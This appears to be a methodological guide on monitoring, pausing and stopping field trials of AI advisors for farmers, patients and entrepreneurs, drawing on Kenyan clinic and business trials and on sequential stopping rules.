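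A community monitor is a local person whom the organisers pay to listen for reports of harm. She may hear that a labourer fell ill after spraying, even if he never joined the trial and so gets no calls from its staff. This method probably poses the greatest risk to privacy, because the monitor will still live nearby when the trial is over, and some participants would rather tell a stranger about their debts. The community should help choose her, and the moneylender and the pesticide seller shouldn't be candidates. Each participant should be able to refuse to deal with her. She should pass on what people ask her to and not keep notes about her neighbours. In an emergency, she or any other staff member must get the person to care before filling in the form.

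### What physicians saw in the notes

To detect harm, Penda's rollout study mainly measured mistakes in clinicians' notes, while its later trial measured what happened to patients.

The rollout study's headline count is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know which clinicians had the AI, or that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

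The AI mostly runs in the background. After a month's settling-in period, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in choosing tests. For treatment, this meant about one fewer error for every 14 visits.

However, the physicians could judge only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the AI wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. OpenAI, which paid for the study, also chose the panel and took part in the analysis. Patients reported no clear difference. Among those who answered the day-8 call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

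The safety reports included one death in each group. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died. The software had raised several red alerts and advised giving oxygen, but this happened early on, when alerts did not always display properly, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died. The AI was running in shadow mode there, so the clinician couldn't see several red alerts it had logged calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

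No one can know whether either alert would have saved a life, but the second case raises a problem for any trial that runs an advisor silently in its comparison group. If staff act on the hidden alerts, the comparison becomes less informative. If they don't, the organisers hold unread warnings about people in danger. A reasonable compromise is to agree beforehand on a short list of emergencies for which the system messages a senior clinician in both groups. This would weaken the comparison only for those emergencies, where withholding a warning would be hardest to justify.

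### What happened to the patients

In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing whose clinicians had the AI. If a patient didn't answer, the assistants tried again daily, for up to two weeks after the last patient's follow-up ended. They lost touch with 90 patients, fewer than 1%.

That is an excellent result, though the trial had left out people who wouldn't or couldn't take such calls. The losses were also uneven, with 61 in the AI arm and 29 in the other. This matters because there were few bad outcomes.

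The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, a delayed referral, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians separately reviewed a summary of each reported event and decided whether it was a treatment failure and whether it was related to the original visit. If the two disagreed, a third physician decided. The summaries did not show which arm the patient was in or what the AI had advised. This procedure, called blinded adjudication, stops people who believe in the tool from explaining away its failures.

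Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison arm (2.0%). The researchers compared the arms with an odds ratio. The odds are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one, and the ratio divides the odds in the AI arm by the odds in the other. From the raw counts it is

(102/4,591) ÷ (94/4,560) ≈ 1.08,

so the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the ratio became 0.77, or 23% lower odds with the AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08. The AI might therefore have prevented a fair share of failures, done nothing, or caused a few.

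### How the adjusted and raw figures can disagree

An invented example with two clinics shows how adjustment can reverse a result.

| | With AI: patients | With AI: failures | Without AI: patients | Without AI: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 600 | 24 (4%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 400 | 3 (0.75%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) | 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) |

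Patients do better with the AI in each clinic, yet the AI looks worse overall because most of its patients come from the clinic where more treatments fail with or without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic removes the distortion by comparing patients with others at the same clinic.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why their figures point in opposite directions, but something similar probably happened. Because the trial randomised clinicians, the two arms had very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm and 9% in the other arm, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at the clinics over-represented in the AI arm, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was.

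The adjusted figure is the better guide, though it depends on the statistical model and doesn't show that the AI helped. NPR described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Few listeners would guess from this that slightly more patients in the AI arm had a treatment failure. Organisers should publish both figures and explain any conflict between them.

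Clinicians with the AI again wrote better notes. When the panel rated 2,000 consultations, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the AI. But the researchers detected no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or in how they managed high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition. In interviews with 826 patients, the median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 in both arms.

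Clinicians classed 50% of eligible patients in the AI arm as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54% in the other arm. The researchers suggest that the AI had already recognised some of these patients as having diabetes. It might also have led clinicians to overlook some people at risk. Two weeks of calls could not show the harm from that, so this difference needs longer follow-up.

### Deaths and hospital admissions

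The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, of which 27 were hospital admissions and six were deaths. Research assistants looked for these events during the follow-up calls, and staff checked clinical records where necessary. A study physician reviewed each case in consultation with the lead researcher, and the independent panel then made the final judgement about its cause. The panel attributed none of the 33 to the AI. The team had to notify the sponsor, the ethics committees and the independent safety board within 48 hours of learning of an event and send details within five working days.

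Organisers of other trials could copy most of this, but the 48-hour limit can be misleading because it runs from when the investigators learn of the event. If a child died on day 4, they might hear about it only on day 14. A trial of an advisor that answers questions about sick infants needs a follow-up call the next day and a number that relatives can ring at any hour.

It is also hard to judge from individual cases whether an advisor caused a death, because it may have contributed by failing to give a warning. Comparing the trial arms avoids this problem. In the AI arm, 14 participants died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the other arm. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI could have cut the odds of these outcomes by 70% or almost doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that care with the AI is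 as safe as care without it. Their summary nevertheless calls the AI "safe", although 31 patients with these outcomes are too few to establish that.

A rural clinic without Penda's laboratories, where many patients can't read a prescription, might see more harm from the same advice.

### A loss hidden in an average

Sometimes nobody can recognise the harm in any single case. In 2023, Otis and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. Half, chosen at random, received a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The others received a written business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers asked everyone about sales and profits three times before this and four times in the two months after.

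On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But the researchers had said in advance they would also compare businesses that started above the median with those that started below it. The stronger businesses did about 15% better with the adviser than without it, and the weaker ones did about 8% worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker businesses and says only that the stronger ones "may have benefited".

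The harm is better established than the benefit. Otis and colleagues corrected their results for the number of comparisons they made. After this correction, if the adviser had no effect on weaker businesses, a difference as large as the one they found would turn up by chance about 2% of the time. For stronger businesses, the figure was 9%.

A shopkeeper who was earning less because of the AI adviser had little chance of noticing. Average monthly profits rose by 37% in the group with the adviser and 28% in the group without it, so her profits could grow even if they would have grown more without the advice. She would have had no reason to complain. Reading the logs would not have helped either, because weak and strong performers asked similar questions and got similar advice. A model trained to tell weak from strong performers by their questions did no better than guessing. Finding the loss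 required a comparison with similar businesses that did not have the adviser.

In February 2024, Otis and colleagues thought the loss occurred because weaker entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder tasks. They now think weaker and stronger entrepreneurs fared differently because they acted on different suggestions. Among weaker entrepreneurs without the AI, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. These steps cost money and may not have brought in enough new customers. Stronger entrepreneurs more often found ideas that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe.

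This is plausible but far from certain. The researchers looked for an explanation after seeing the results, and the interval around the 12 points runs from about 1 to 23. Answers to their planned survey questions about management, innovation and use of technology showed no consistent pattern. Weaker businesses may also have had less cash to carry them through a failed promotion, even if their owners' judgement was just as good.

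Otis and colleagues write that the losses "gave us pause". They defend the trial by arguing that nobody knew beforehand which group would do better, that participants had agreed and could stop at any time, and that it was better to find out from a few hundred people than from millions. The first and last arguments are good. Freedom to stop is weaker protection, since people use it only if they can tell that the advice is costing them money.

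The trial is not evidence about people who can't read, since more than half of the entrepreneurs had completed college and only 10% had never attended college. A market trader with no schooling may be very good at judging which advice to ignore. The researchers also measured sales and profits but not debts or savings, so their results can't show whether an AI advisor would lead people into loans they can't repay.

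### Groups to name before the trial starts

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, written by the researchers behind the entrepreneur trial for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, recommends that organisations make three checks for uneven effects: whether some groups use the tool less, whether they ask different questions or get different answers, and whether their decisions turn out worse. In that trial, the first two checks would have found nothing wrong.

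The third check is reliable only if organisers choose the groups in advance. A team that tests 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰), even if the advisor harms nobody. A team that chooses its groups after seeing the data can also leave out those with unwelcome results. Otis and colleagues chose three characteristics in advance: starting performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only starting performance made a detectable difference, which they could test because they had collected sales and profits before anyone received the advisor.

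The clinic trial's planned groups were based on age, type of illness and time of visit. An advisor trial for people with low literacy should also group people by reading ability. Language or dialect, gender, starting income, and whether someone owns or borrows a phone are strong candidates too, because each could affect what a person hears, what she does about it, or how well she can absorb a loss. Adding many more groups would bring back the problem of false alarms.

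The organisers then need to compare rates, because the group at greatest risk may not have the most cases. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 users in the earlier example can't read, and that six of the 20 people harmed are among them. The advisor has then harmed 3% of non-readers and 0.8% of readers. The check-in calls would find about four of the six non-readers and nine of the 14 readers. A manager who looked only at these counts might decide that reading ability makes no difference, or even that readers are at greater risk. If the non-readers mostly borrow phones and staff reach only half of them, the calls will find just two of the six.

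With numbers this small, the trial could end before any difference is statistically convincing. Staff should therefore investigate each suspected harm to a non-reader as soon as they hear of it. An agronomist could visit all four farmers in a day or two, look at what they sprayed, and listen to the calls in which they asked about it.

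## Deciding when to pause or stop

If the agronomist finds that all four farmers sprayed a dose the advisor had given them, and that it ruined their crops, the organisers have to decide quickly whether everyone else may go on using the service. This is a bad time to work out a policy, because the evidence is thin, the trial has already cost a lot of money, and another farmer may be about to spray. Organisers should therefore write their stopping rules before they enrol anyone. Researchers have often neglected to do this. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey of cancer trials in which 22 of 38 organisers had no rule for stopping early.

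### Ending a trial and pausing one

Organisers may end a trial early if the advisor does harm, or if it works so well that the comparison group should have it too. They may also end it for futility, meaning the trial is very unlikely to show a worthwhile benefit even if it runs to the end.

Stopping a trial early for benefit is seldom urgent with an AI advisor, because the comparison group normally keeps the services it had. It can also exaggerate the benefit. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation of each patient*, warned that the first published studies of a new treatment almost always overestimate its benefit, because striking results get published first. A trial stopped when its results look striking has the same problem, and Whitehead (1993), in *Interim analyses and stopping rules in cancer clinical trials*,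 explains that such a trial needs a special form of analysis. It may also include too few people to reveal rare harms or to show whether non-readers benefited.

Stopping a trial for futility mainly saves money and people's time. If a ministry would pay for an advisor only if it raised harvests by at least 3%, and the results so far suggest a gain of 1% at most, another season is unlikely to change the decision. But the ministry will also want to know whether the advisor matches an existing helpline at a tenth of the cost, and the organisers can reasonably continue the trial to find out, as long as nobody is worse off.

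During a pause, the organisers stop enrolling people or switch off the advice while someone finds out what went wrong. They can limit the pause to one topic or one language, so that a fault in the Hausa pesticide answers doesn't cut everyone off from advice on planting dates. If they end the trial, staff must still monitor the people who have already acted on the advice.

### Why frequent looks raise false alarms

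Statisticians often summarise the gap between two trial arms as *z*, the gap divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce). If an advisor makes no difference, *z* will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time, so a team that tests its data once, at the end, has a 5% risk of a false alarm.

A team that tests its results five times at the 5% level has five chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The actual risk is lower because each test includes the data from earlier ones. Pocock gives a risk of 14% for five tests, 19% for ten, 25% for twenty and 53% for a thousand. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm becomes certain. This risk is especially relevant to software teams, because a live dashboard makes it easy to check the results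 every morning.

Pocock illustrates the problem with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the researchers had planned to check the results five times. At the last check, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. That difference is significant at the usual 5% level. But with five checks, each has to use a 1.58% level to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, and the difference was not significant at that level. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

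### Limits that allow for repeated looks

There are several ways to correct for repeated looks, and they differ mainly in how hard they make it to stop early. Peto and colleagues suggested letting a trial run to its planned end unless *z* reaches about 3. This is now called the Haybittle–Peto rule, after Peto and J. L. Haybittle, who had proposed something similar a few years earlier. It is easy to explain, and it is so strict during the trial that the final analysis needs almost no correction. Pocock's own method uses the same limit at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a limit that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks and a 5% risk of a false alarm in one direction, the O'Brien–Fleming limit at look *i* is

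1.75 × √(5/*i*),

which gives about 3.9 at the first look and 1.75 at the last.

Pocock's method and O'Brien and Fleming's both require the organisers to fix the number of looks in advance. Lan and DeMets (1983) removed that requirement in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*. In their method, the organisers choose before the trial how fast to use up the 5% risk. If they divide it evenly over five looks, they use one percentage point at the first, so the first limit is 2.33, the value that chance alone would exceed 1% of the time. Each later limit depends only on the looks so far, so the board can add a meeting if recruitment is slow, though it must not change the plan after seeing the data.

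| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| Pocock | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Even spending | 2.33 | 2.22 | 2.12 | 2.03 | 1.96 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 3.92 | 2.77 | 2.26 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.645 |

These limits on *z* are one-sided. The O'Brien–Fleming limits suit a decision about benefit, where there is little reason to hurry, but they are a poor choice for harm because an advisor could do a great deal of damage before *z* reached 3.9.

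Under a Bayesian rule, the organisers first state how likely they think harm is, update that estimate as results arrive, and pause if the probability of harm passes a threshold. This tells the board what it most wants to know, which is how likely the advisor is to be causing harm, but checking the results repeatedly still raises the chance of stopping by mistake. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 20 looks that stopped once the treatment was 97.5% likely to be better. When the treatment made no difference, the trial still stopped 13.5% of the time. To bring that down to 2.5%, they had to raise the threshold to about 99.8%.

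Some newer tests remain valid however often anyone looks at the results, and *Safe Testing* (2019) sets out much of the theory. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the idea as a bet. A bettor starts with $1, and each time a farmer suffers a serious loss, she bets 20% of her money that the farmer was in the AI arm. If the arms are the same size and the advisor makes no difference, every bet is fair, and the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. If she does, the organisers have good evidence of harm, however often they checked. The money she holds is called an e-value.

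This freedom can make a real effect harder to detect. Sokolova and Sokolov found that, with 20 scheduled looks, a corrected boundary detected a real effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the betting test and 68.8% for the corrected Bayesian rule. When monitoring was continuous, the betting test detected the effect more often than the boundary did. An advisor trial could sensibly use an error-spending boundary for the board's scheduled meetings and a betting test for harms that staff record every day.

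### Why harm should need less proof

Drug regulators accept that a trial can be stopped for harm on weaker evidence than would be needed to stop it for benefit. In its 2006 guidance on monitoring boards, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that a board may recommend ending a trial because of a trend towards harm, even if an equally strong trend towards benefit would not justify ending it. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, the agency's 2024 draft revision describes lower thresholds for harm as usual practice. Lan and DeMets likewise wanted a separate stopping boundary to protect patients from toxicity, because trials are not run to prove that a new treatment is harmful.

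The case for asymmetry rests on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the advisor is harmful, *H* what a harmful advisor costs a farmer over the next season, and *B* what she loses if the organisers withdraw a good one. Considering only her interests, they should withdraw it when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If a good advisor is worth $20 to a participant and a harmful one costs her $80 on average, the threshold for pausing or stopping is a 20% chance that the advisor is harmful (20/(20 + 80)). This is far below the 95% certainty that scientists often want before announcing a finding.

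On its own, this rule would prevent many trials from starting, because experts who are uncertain may see a one-in-five chance of harm at the outset. The rule also ignores the knowledge gained from the trial, which could benefit millions of later users. People can agree to bear some risk for that knowledge, which justifies a threshold above 20%. But someone who couldn't explain what might go wrong has not knowingly agreed to much of that risk. The less a participant understands the risk, the less weight the organisers may give to benefits for future users when deciding how long to leave her exposed.

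A participant with low literacy is less able to stop using the advisor on her own. If she can't tell that the advice is costing her money, someone else has to stop it for her, and on weaker evidence than she would have needed to decide for herself.

A serious objection is that early results vary widely, and a rule that reacts to every swing will lead to good tools being dropped. If a trial checks its results five times against a one-sided 5% limit, without correcting for the repeated checks, an advisor that makes no difference would set off a harm alarm about one time in eight. An advisor that helps would do so less often, but chance bad results among its first few hundred users could still trigger an alarm. Newspapers would then report that the AI had ruined farmers' crops, and the ministry would drop it. The farmers who lost most would be those with nobody else to ask. Peto and colleagues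 had good reason to warn that statistically significant differences in small trials are often wrong.

The reply is a good argument against ending a trial on weak evidence, but a much weaker one against pausing it. During a two-week pause, a farmer misses a little advice, which she may be able to get from a human helpline. The organisers can therefore require less evidence to pause the trial than to end it. They still have to consider the harm from needless pauses, because two weeks can be the whole spraying season. A reasonable compromise is to accept a 10% risk of a needless pause over the whole trial. If the organisers check the data five times and use the same limit each time, they would pause when *z* reaches about 1.8.

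### One trial, several answers

Suppose that 1,500 farmers in each arm will take part, and that the board looks five times. At the first look, 15 of 300 farmers in the control arm have had a serious loss, defined in advance as losing more than half the harvest. In the AI arm, 27 of 300 have. The rates are 5% and 9%, and the rate for both arms together is 42/600, or 7%. The standard error of the gap is

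√(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/300 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.0208,

so *z* = 0.04/0.0208 ≈ 1.92.

This crosses the uncorrected one-sided limit of 1.645, so a team that had planned only one look could call it evidence of harm at the 5% level. It also crosses the limit of 1.8, so a board using that rule would pause the trial but not end it. It doesn't cross Pocock's corrected limit of 2.12 or the Haybittle–Peto limit of 3.

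All this assumes that the organisers randomised individual farmers. If they randomised villages, farmers in the same village share soil, weather and gossip, so 300 farmers provide less information than 300 unconnected people would. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With a design effect of 1.5,

*z* ≈ 1.92/√1.5 ≈ 1.57,

which crosses none of these limits. A team that forgot to allow for the villages would have paused the trial on evidence that its own rule counted as too weak.

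The other methods give a similar picture. If the organisers started with no view about either arm's loss rate, the probability that the AI arm's true rate is higher would be about 97% with individual randomisation and 94% with villages. The bettor would have won 27 times and lost 15 times, leaving her with

1.2²⁷ × 0.8¹⁵ ≈ $4.83,

well short of the $10 that corresponds to a 10% risk of a false alarm. With villages she would have less evidence still, and would have to bet on whole villages instead of single farmers.

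The FDA treats such limits as guides for a board's judgement, so a board that sees a *z* of 1.57 should not just wait for the next scheduled look. It can ask an agronomist to examine the 27 losses within days. If a flood caused most of them and the farmers had never asked the advisor about it, the trial can go on. If ten of those farmers sprayed a wrong dose that the advisor had given them, the board should pause the pesticide advice at once, whatever *z* is.

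### How the Kenyan clinic trial was governed

Unlike many technology trials, the randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda Health had an independent data and safety monitoring board, with five members. Agweyu and colleagues report that the board could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial, and that its scheduled reviews included an early one after the first 1,000 patients.

The early review could catch a disaster or a broken procedure, but not much else. At an average of about 113 patients a day, the trial reached 1,000 in nine days, before anyone was due the day-14 call that completed the main outcome. By the time the last of those 1,000 had been in the trial for two weeks, roughly 2,600 people would have joined. The first 1,000 patients would also produce only about 20 treatment failures. Even if the AI had doubled the failure rate, from 10 in 500 patients to 20 in 500, *z* would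 have been only about 1.5 after allowing for the design effect of 1.5 that the researchers assumed when planning the trial.

The researchers set no formal rule for stopping on efficacy, reasoning that the software advised clinicians and did not manage patients automatically. This is a poor reason, because a rule for stopping on benefit exists to keep the comparison group from missing out on something that works, and they can miss out whether the software advises clinicians or treats patients directly. A better defence is that recruitment lasted only 12 weeks and each outcome took two weeks to arrive, so stopping early could have made very little difference.

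The lack of a limit for harm matters more. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no prespecified safety framework, so the board could act but had no agreed point at which it should. Clinicians' control over treatment is not a substitute for a limit, since in the earlier review at Penda they let through more than half of the harmful advice. The board could have applied a limit by the middle of the trial. With 5,000 patients, a rise from 50 failures in 2,500 to 75 in 2,500 would have given a *z* of about 1.85, enough for a pause under the rule suggested above.

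The trial also had no non-inferiority framework. In a non-inferiority test, researchers state beforehand how much worse a new service may be and then check whether the results rule out anything beyond that margin. The AI's estimated effect lay between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. If the researchers had set a margin of, say, five extra failures per 1,000, the trial could have passed, and they could have made a much firmer statement about safety. Choosing the margin now would prove little, because anyone can pick one that the results satisfy.

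Deaths and hospital admissions are harder still. After the board's first meeting, the trial's sponsor, PATH, hired two independent academics to calculate how many more patients the trial would need to add a reduction in these events as a main outcome. They estimated that detecting a modest difference would need more than 100,000 patients, which would have taken nearly two and a half years at the trial's pace. The organisers reasonably decided not to extend the trial. But organisers of a trial of ordinary size can't wait for a statistical difference in deaths before they act, so they need rules that a single event can trigger.

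### Rules that need no statistics

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) set rules for when to interrupt a conversation. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients described their symptoms to a Google chatbot before an appointment while a physician watched live. The physician had to interrupt if there was an immediate danger of harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Straight afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

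No physician had to stop a chat. By the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be up to about 3% of conversations. The participants also spoke English, could use a computer, and had already been judged by clinic staff not to need emergency care. A rural service could not come close to affording one physician per conversation. But the four criteria are clear enough for a nurse or field worker to apply on the spot, and the correction afterwards is worth copying wherever staff listen to calls.

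Other events should trigger a pause for many users at once. The clearest is a confirmed lethal recommendation, meaning advice that two experts agree could plausibly kill someone who followed it. The pause should happen even if nobody has acted on the advice. Staff should block the topic while the experts decide, because if the alarm is false, users will lose only a few hours of advice about one subject.

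A single lethal answer should pause the trial but not automatically end it. If an advisor gives one lethal answer in 10,000 and 1,000 farmers ask it ten questions each, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Staff on a human helpline with the same number of calls might make a lethal mistake too. The pause gives the team time to find out whether the cause is narrow, such as a mistranslated product name, or whether the advisor invents doses whenever its documents don't contain one. If it invents doses, the team should keep all dose advice switched off.

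A failed language check is another good reason to pause, since the check can find a fault before any farmer does. Each week, staff can play recorded questions to the service in every dialect and ask local listeners to repeat the doses they hear in reply. If a listener repeats "half a cap" as "five caps" even once, staff should route callers in that dialect to a person until the team fixes the fault.

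The organisers should also act when they lose contact with a group, even without evidence of harm, because they promised to watch for harm and are no longer doing so. The overall response rate can hide this problem if staff reach far fewer non-readers than readers. In that case, the organisers should stop enrolling non-readers, send visitors to those who haven't answered, and, if contact doesn't recover within a week, switch off the riskier advice for that group.

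The list should also include faults in the trial itself. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison arm access to the AI. Staff noticed and corrected the error, which accounted for only 45 protocol violations. In a trial where the AI advises farmers directly, the same kind of error could expose people to the AI who had never agreed to use it.

### When the harm appears only at harvest

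All these rules work only if someone can see the harm while there is still time to act. A crop loss may take four months to appear, and by then everyone in the trial will have sprayed. Pocock described the same problem with cancer drugs. If doctors need three months to tell whether a tumour has responded, more patients will join the trial before the doctors find out which treatment is worse.

Peto and colleagues noted that rapid enrolment in trials for slow diseases could spare doctors from having to assign new patients to a treatment that seems to be doing worse, because everyone would have joined before any trend was visible. This doesn't protect the patients, however. Fast enrolment is the wrong approach for an untested advisor because it would put every farmer's harvest at risk before the organisers had seen a single one.

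Staggered enrolment limits how many people a faulty advisor can harm before anyone notices. Suppose the advisor destroys the crop of one user in 50. If 1,500 farmers start using it in the same season, about 30 lose their harvest before anyone can count the losses. If 150 farmers start in the first season and the rest wait for their results, about three lose theirs. But three losses are too few for a statistical test, so an agronomist has to investigate each one. The trial also takes a year longer, and results from a wet first season may be a poor guide to a dry second one. For advice that could cost a family its income, the extra year is usually worth it.

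Within a season, the board can set limits on early signs of harm. These appear before ruined harvests and are more common, so they give an earlier and clearer signal. If 20 of 200 farmers in the control arm mix a dangerous dose and 40 of 200 in the AI arm do, *z* is about 2.8 within a week or two of spraying. If 5% of the same control arm and 9% of the AI arm lost their harvest, *z* would be only about 1.6, and the board would have to wait months for that result. The early sign has to be one that agronomists know leads to losses.

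Loans can go bad even later than crops, so staff should keep calling borrowers after the advisor is gone. Results that arrive after the decision to stop can also change the trial's findings. *ICH Adaptive designs for clinical trials E20*, maj-biostat's notes on a draft international guideline, explains that researchers should report the result both as it stood when they decided to stop and with the later data included.

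### A model set of rules

The numbers below are starting points for a farm or health advisor, and each trial should adjust them with its board before enrolment.

| Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller in immediate danger | Staff member on duty | At once | Take over the call and get the person to care |
| Suspected lethal recommendation | Staff member on duty; two experts then confirm it | Block within an hour, confirm within a day | Switch off the topic for everyone and trace those who heard similar advice |
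| Dangerous error in a language check | Safety lead | Same day | Send callers in that dialect to a person |
| Staff reach under 80% of any named group | Trial manager | Three days | Stop enrolling that group, start visits, and restrict risky advice after a week |
| *z* for serious harm reaches 1.8 | Monitoring board | Two days | Pause the advice, examine every case, and decide within 14 days whether to resume |
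| *z* for serious harm reaches 3, or the team can't fix a confirmed danger | Monitoring board, then the sponsor | One day | End the use of the advisor and keep following participants |
| *z* for benefit crosses the O'Brien–Fleming limit | Monitoring board | Next meeting | Consider ending the trial, but only if non-readers benefit too |
| A worthwhile benefit has become very unlikely | Monitoring board | Next meeting | Consider ending the trial; the rule is not binding |

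Pausing the service should be easier than restarting it. A junior nurse who hears a dangerous answer must be able to block the topic without the chief executive's approval, and managers shouldn't penalise her if she turns out to be wrong. Restarting should need the monitoring board's agreement, because the advisor's developers will be impatient to have it back. If the board can't agree within 14 days that it is safe to resume, the pause should last until the end of the season.

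The people running the trial shouldn't see interim comparisons between the arms. Pocock warned that repeated interim results can change how investigators behave, especially when a difference is interesting but unproven. A field worker who hears that the AI arm is doing better may promote the AI more, or look less carefully for harm. The board, however, should know which arm is which. The FDA advises against relying on labels like "group A" and "group B", which are all some boards see, because a board can't weigh risks against benefits without knowing which group received the new treatment.

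### Telling people and replacing the service

Switching off an advisor can itself do harm. A farmer may be halfway through a course of spraying, or a mother may ring at night about a baby who has got worse. If the line is dead, they may follow the last advice they got, which could be the advice that led to the pause.

The organisers should therefore record the withdrawal message before the trial starts, in every language and dialect, using the voice of a real person. It should play as soon as anyone calls:

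> This is Lakshmi from the university. The machine has stopped giving advice about sprays because it told some farmers to use too much. If it gave you an amount in the last two weeks, do not spray. Keep the container closed and away from children. If you have already sprayed and you feel sick, go to the clinic now and take the container with you. Stay on the line and a person will help you. You have done nothing wrong, and this call is free.

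The message opens with what has changed and then tells the caller what to do. It doesn't mention a "technical issue", because she could then still think the old advice was sound. The organisers should test the message on local listeners with teach-back, as with the consent script.

Staff need to contact everyone who received the faulty advice, because people who trust it have no reason to call. They can use the logs to find these people and phone them, starting with those due to spray soonest. If 150 farmers asked about doses in the past two weeks and each call takes ten minutes, the calls will take 25 hours, or one day for four people. Someone should visit anyone who hasn't answered by the next day. If a phone is shared, the caller can give whoever answers a general warning about sprays.

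A replacement for the advisor has to be ready before any pause. For farmers, it could be the existing helpline with extra staff, plus recorded advice on subjects the fault doesn't affect. For sick people, it means a nurse by day and a recording of the danger signs at night. The organisers should set aside enough money at the start to last until the harvest or the end of treatment, since they will struggle to raise more just after a trial has failed.

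Health workers also need something to replace the software when a trial pauses or stops. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, so a nurse who has used the software for a year may be less able to manage without it than she was before the trial. She should have a printed guide to the common dangerous illnesses and a senior clinician's phone number, and her manager should give her fewer patients for the first few days without the software.

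## Changing the model while the trial is running

When a board lets a trial resume after a pause, the advisor has usually changed slightly, because the team has rewritten an instruction or replaced a document to fix the fault. Advisors also change when nothing has gone wrong. A drug company can make and store enough identical tablets for a whole trial, but an AI advisor typically depends on a model that another company runs on its own computers and can update or withdraw. The trial's staff also edit the documents the model draws on and the prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every question.

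Most trials last long enough for model changes to matter. CGD found that the planned length of 741 AI-related trials in a registry for economists averages 11.3 months, or more than three generations of models. CGD defined a generation as the average gap between flagship releases from AI labs, so a new one must arrive at least every 3.8 months on average. At that rate, the 18-month FarmerChat trial in Nakuru would span about five generations. Researchers can keep using the same model after a newer one is released, but they have to switch if the provider withdraws it.

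### Models that disappear and models that change quietly

The Kano researchers kept their model fixed, using one dated version of OpenAI's o1-mini for every patient (AEA RCT Registry, 2026). OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 28 April 2025, four weeks before the last patient's visit, and shut it down on 27 October (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). When the results came out in January 2026, OpenAI no longer offered the model.

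A voice service can lose several parts almost at once. Under OpenAI's current schedule, a telephone advisor that relied on three of its older products would lose its synthetic voice on 6 January 2027, its language model (GPT-4o) on 14 January and its speech recognition on 26 February. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. But it announced GPT-4o's retirement only three months ahead, without giving a reason in the schedule.

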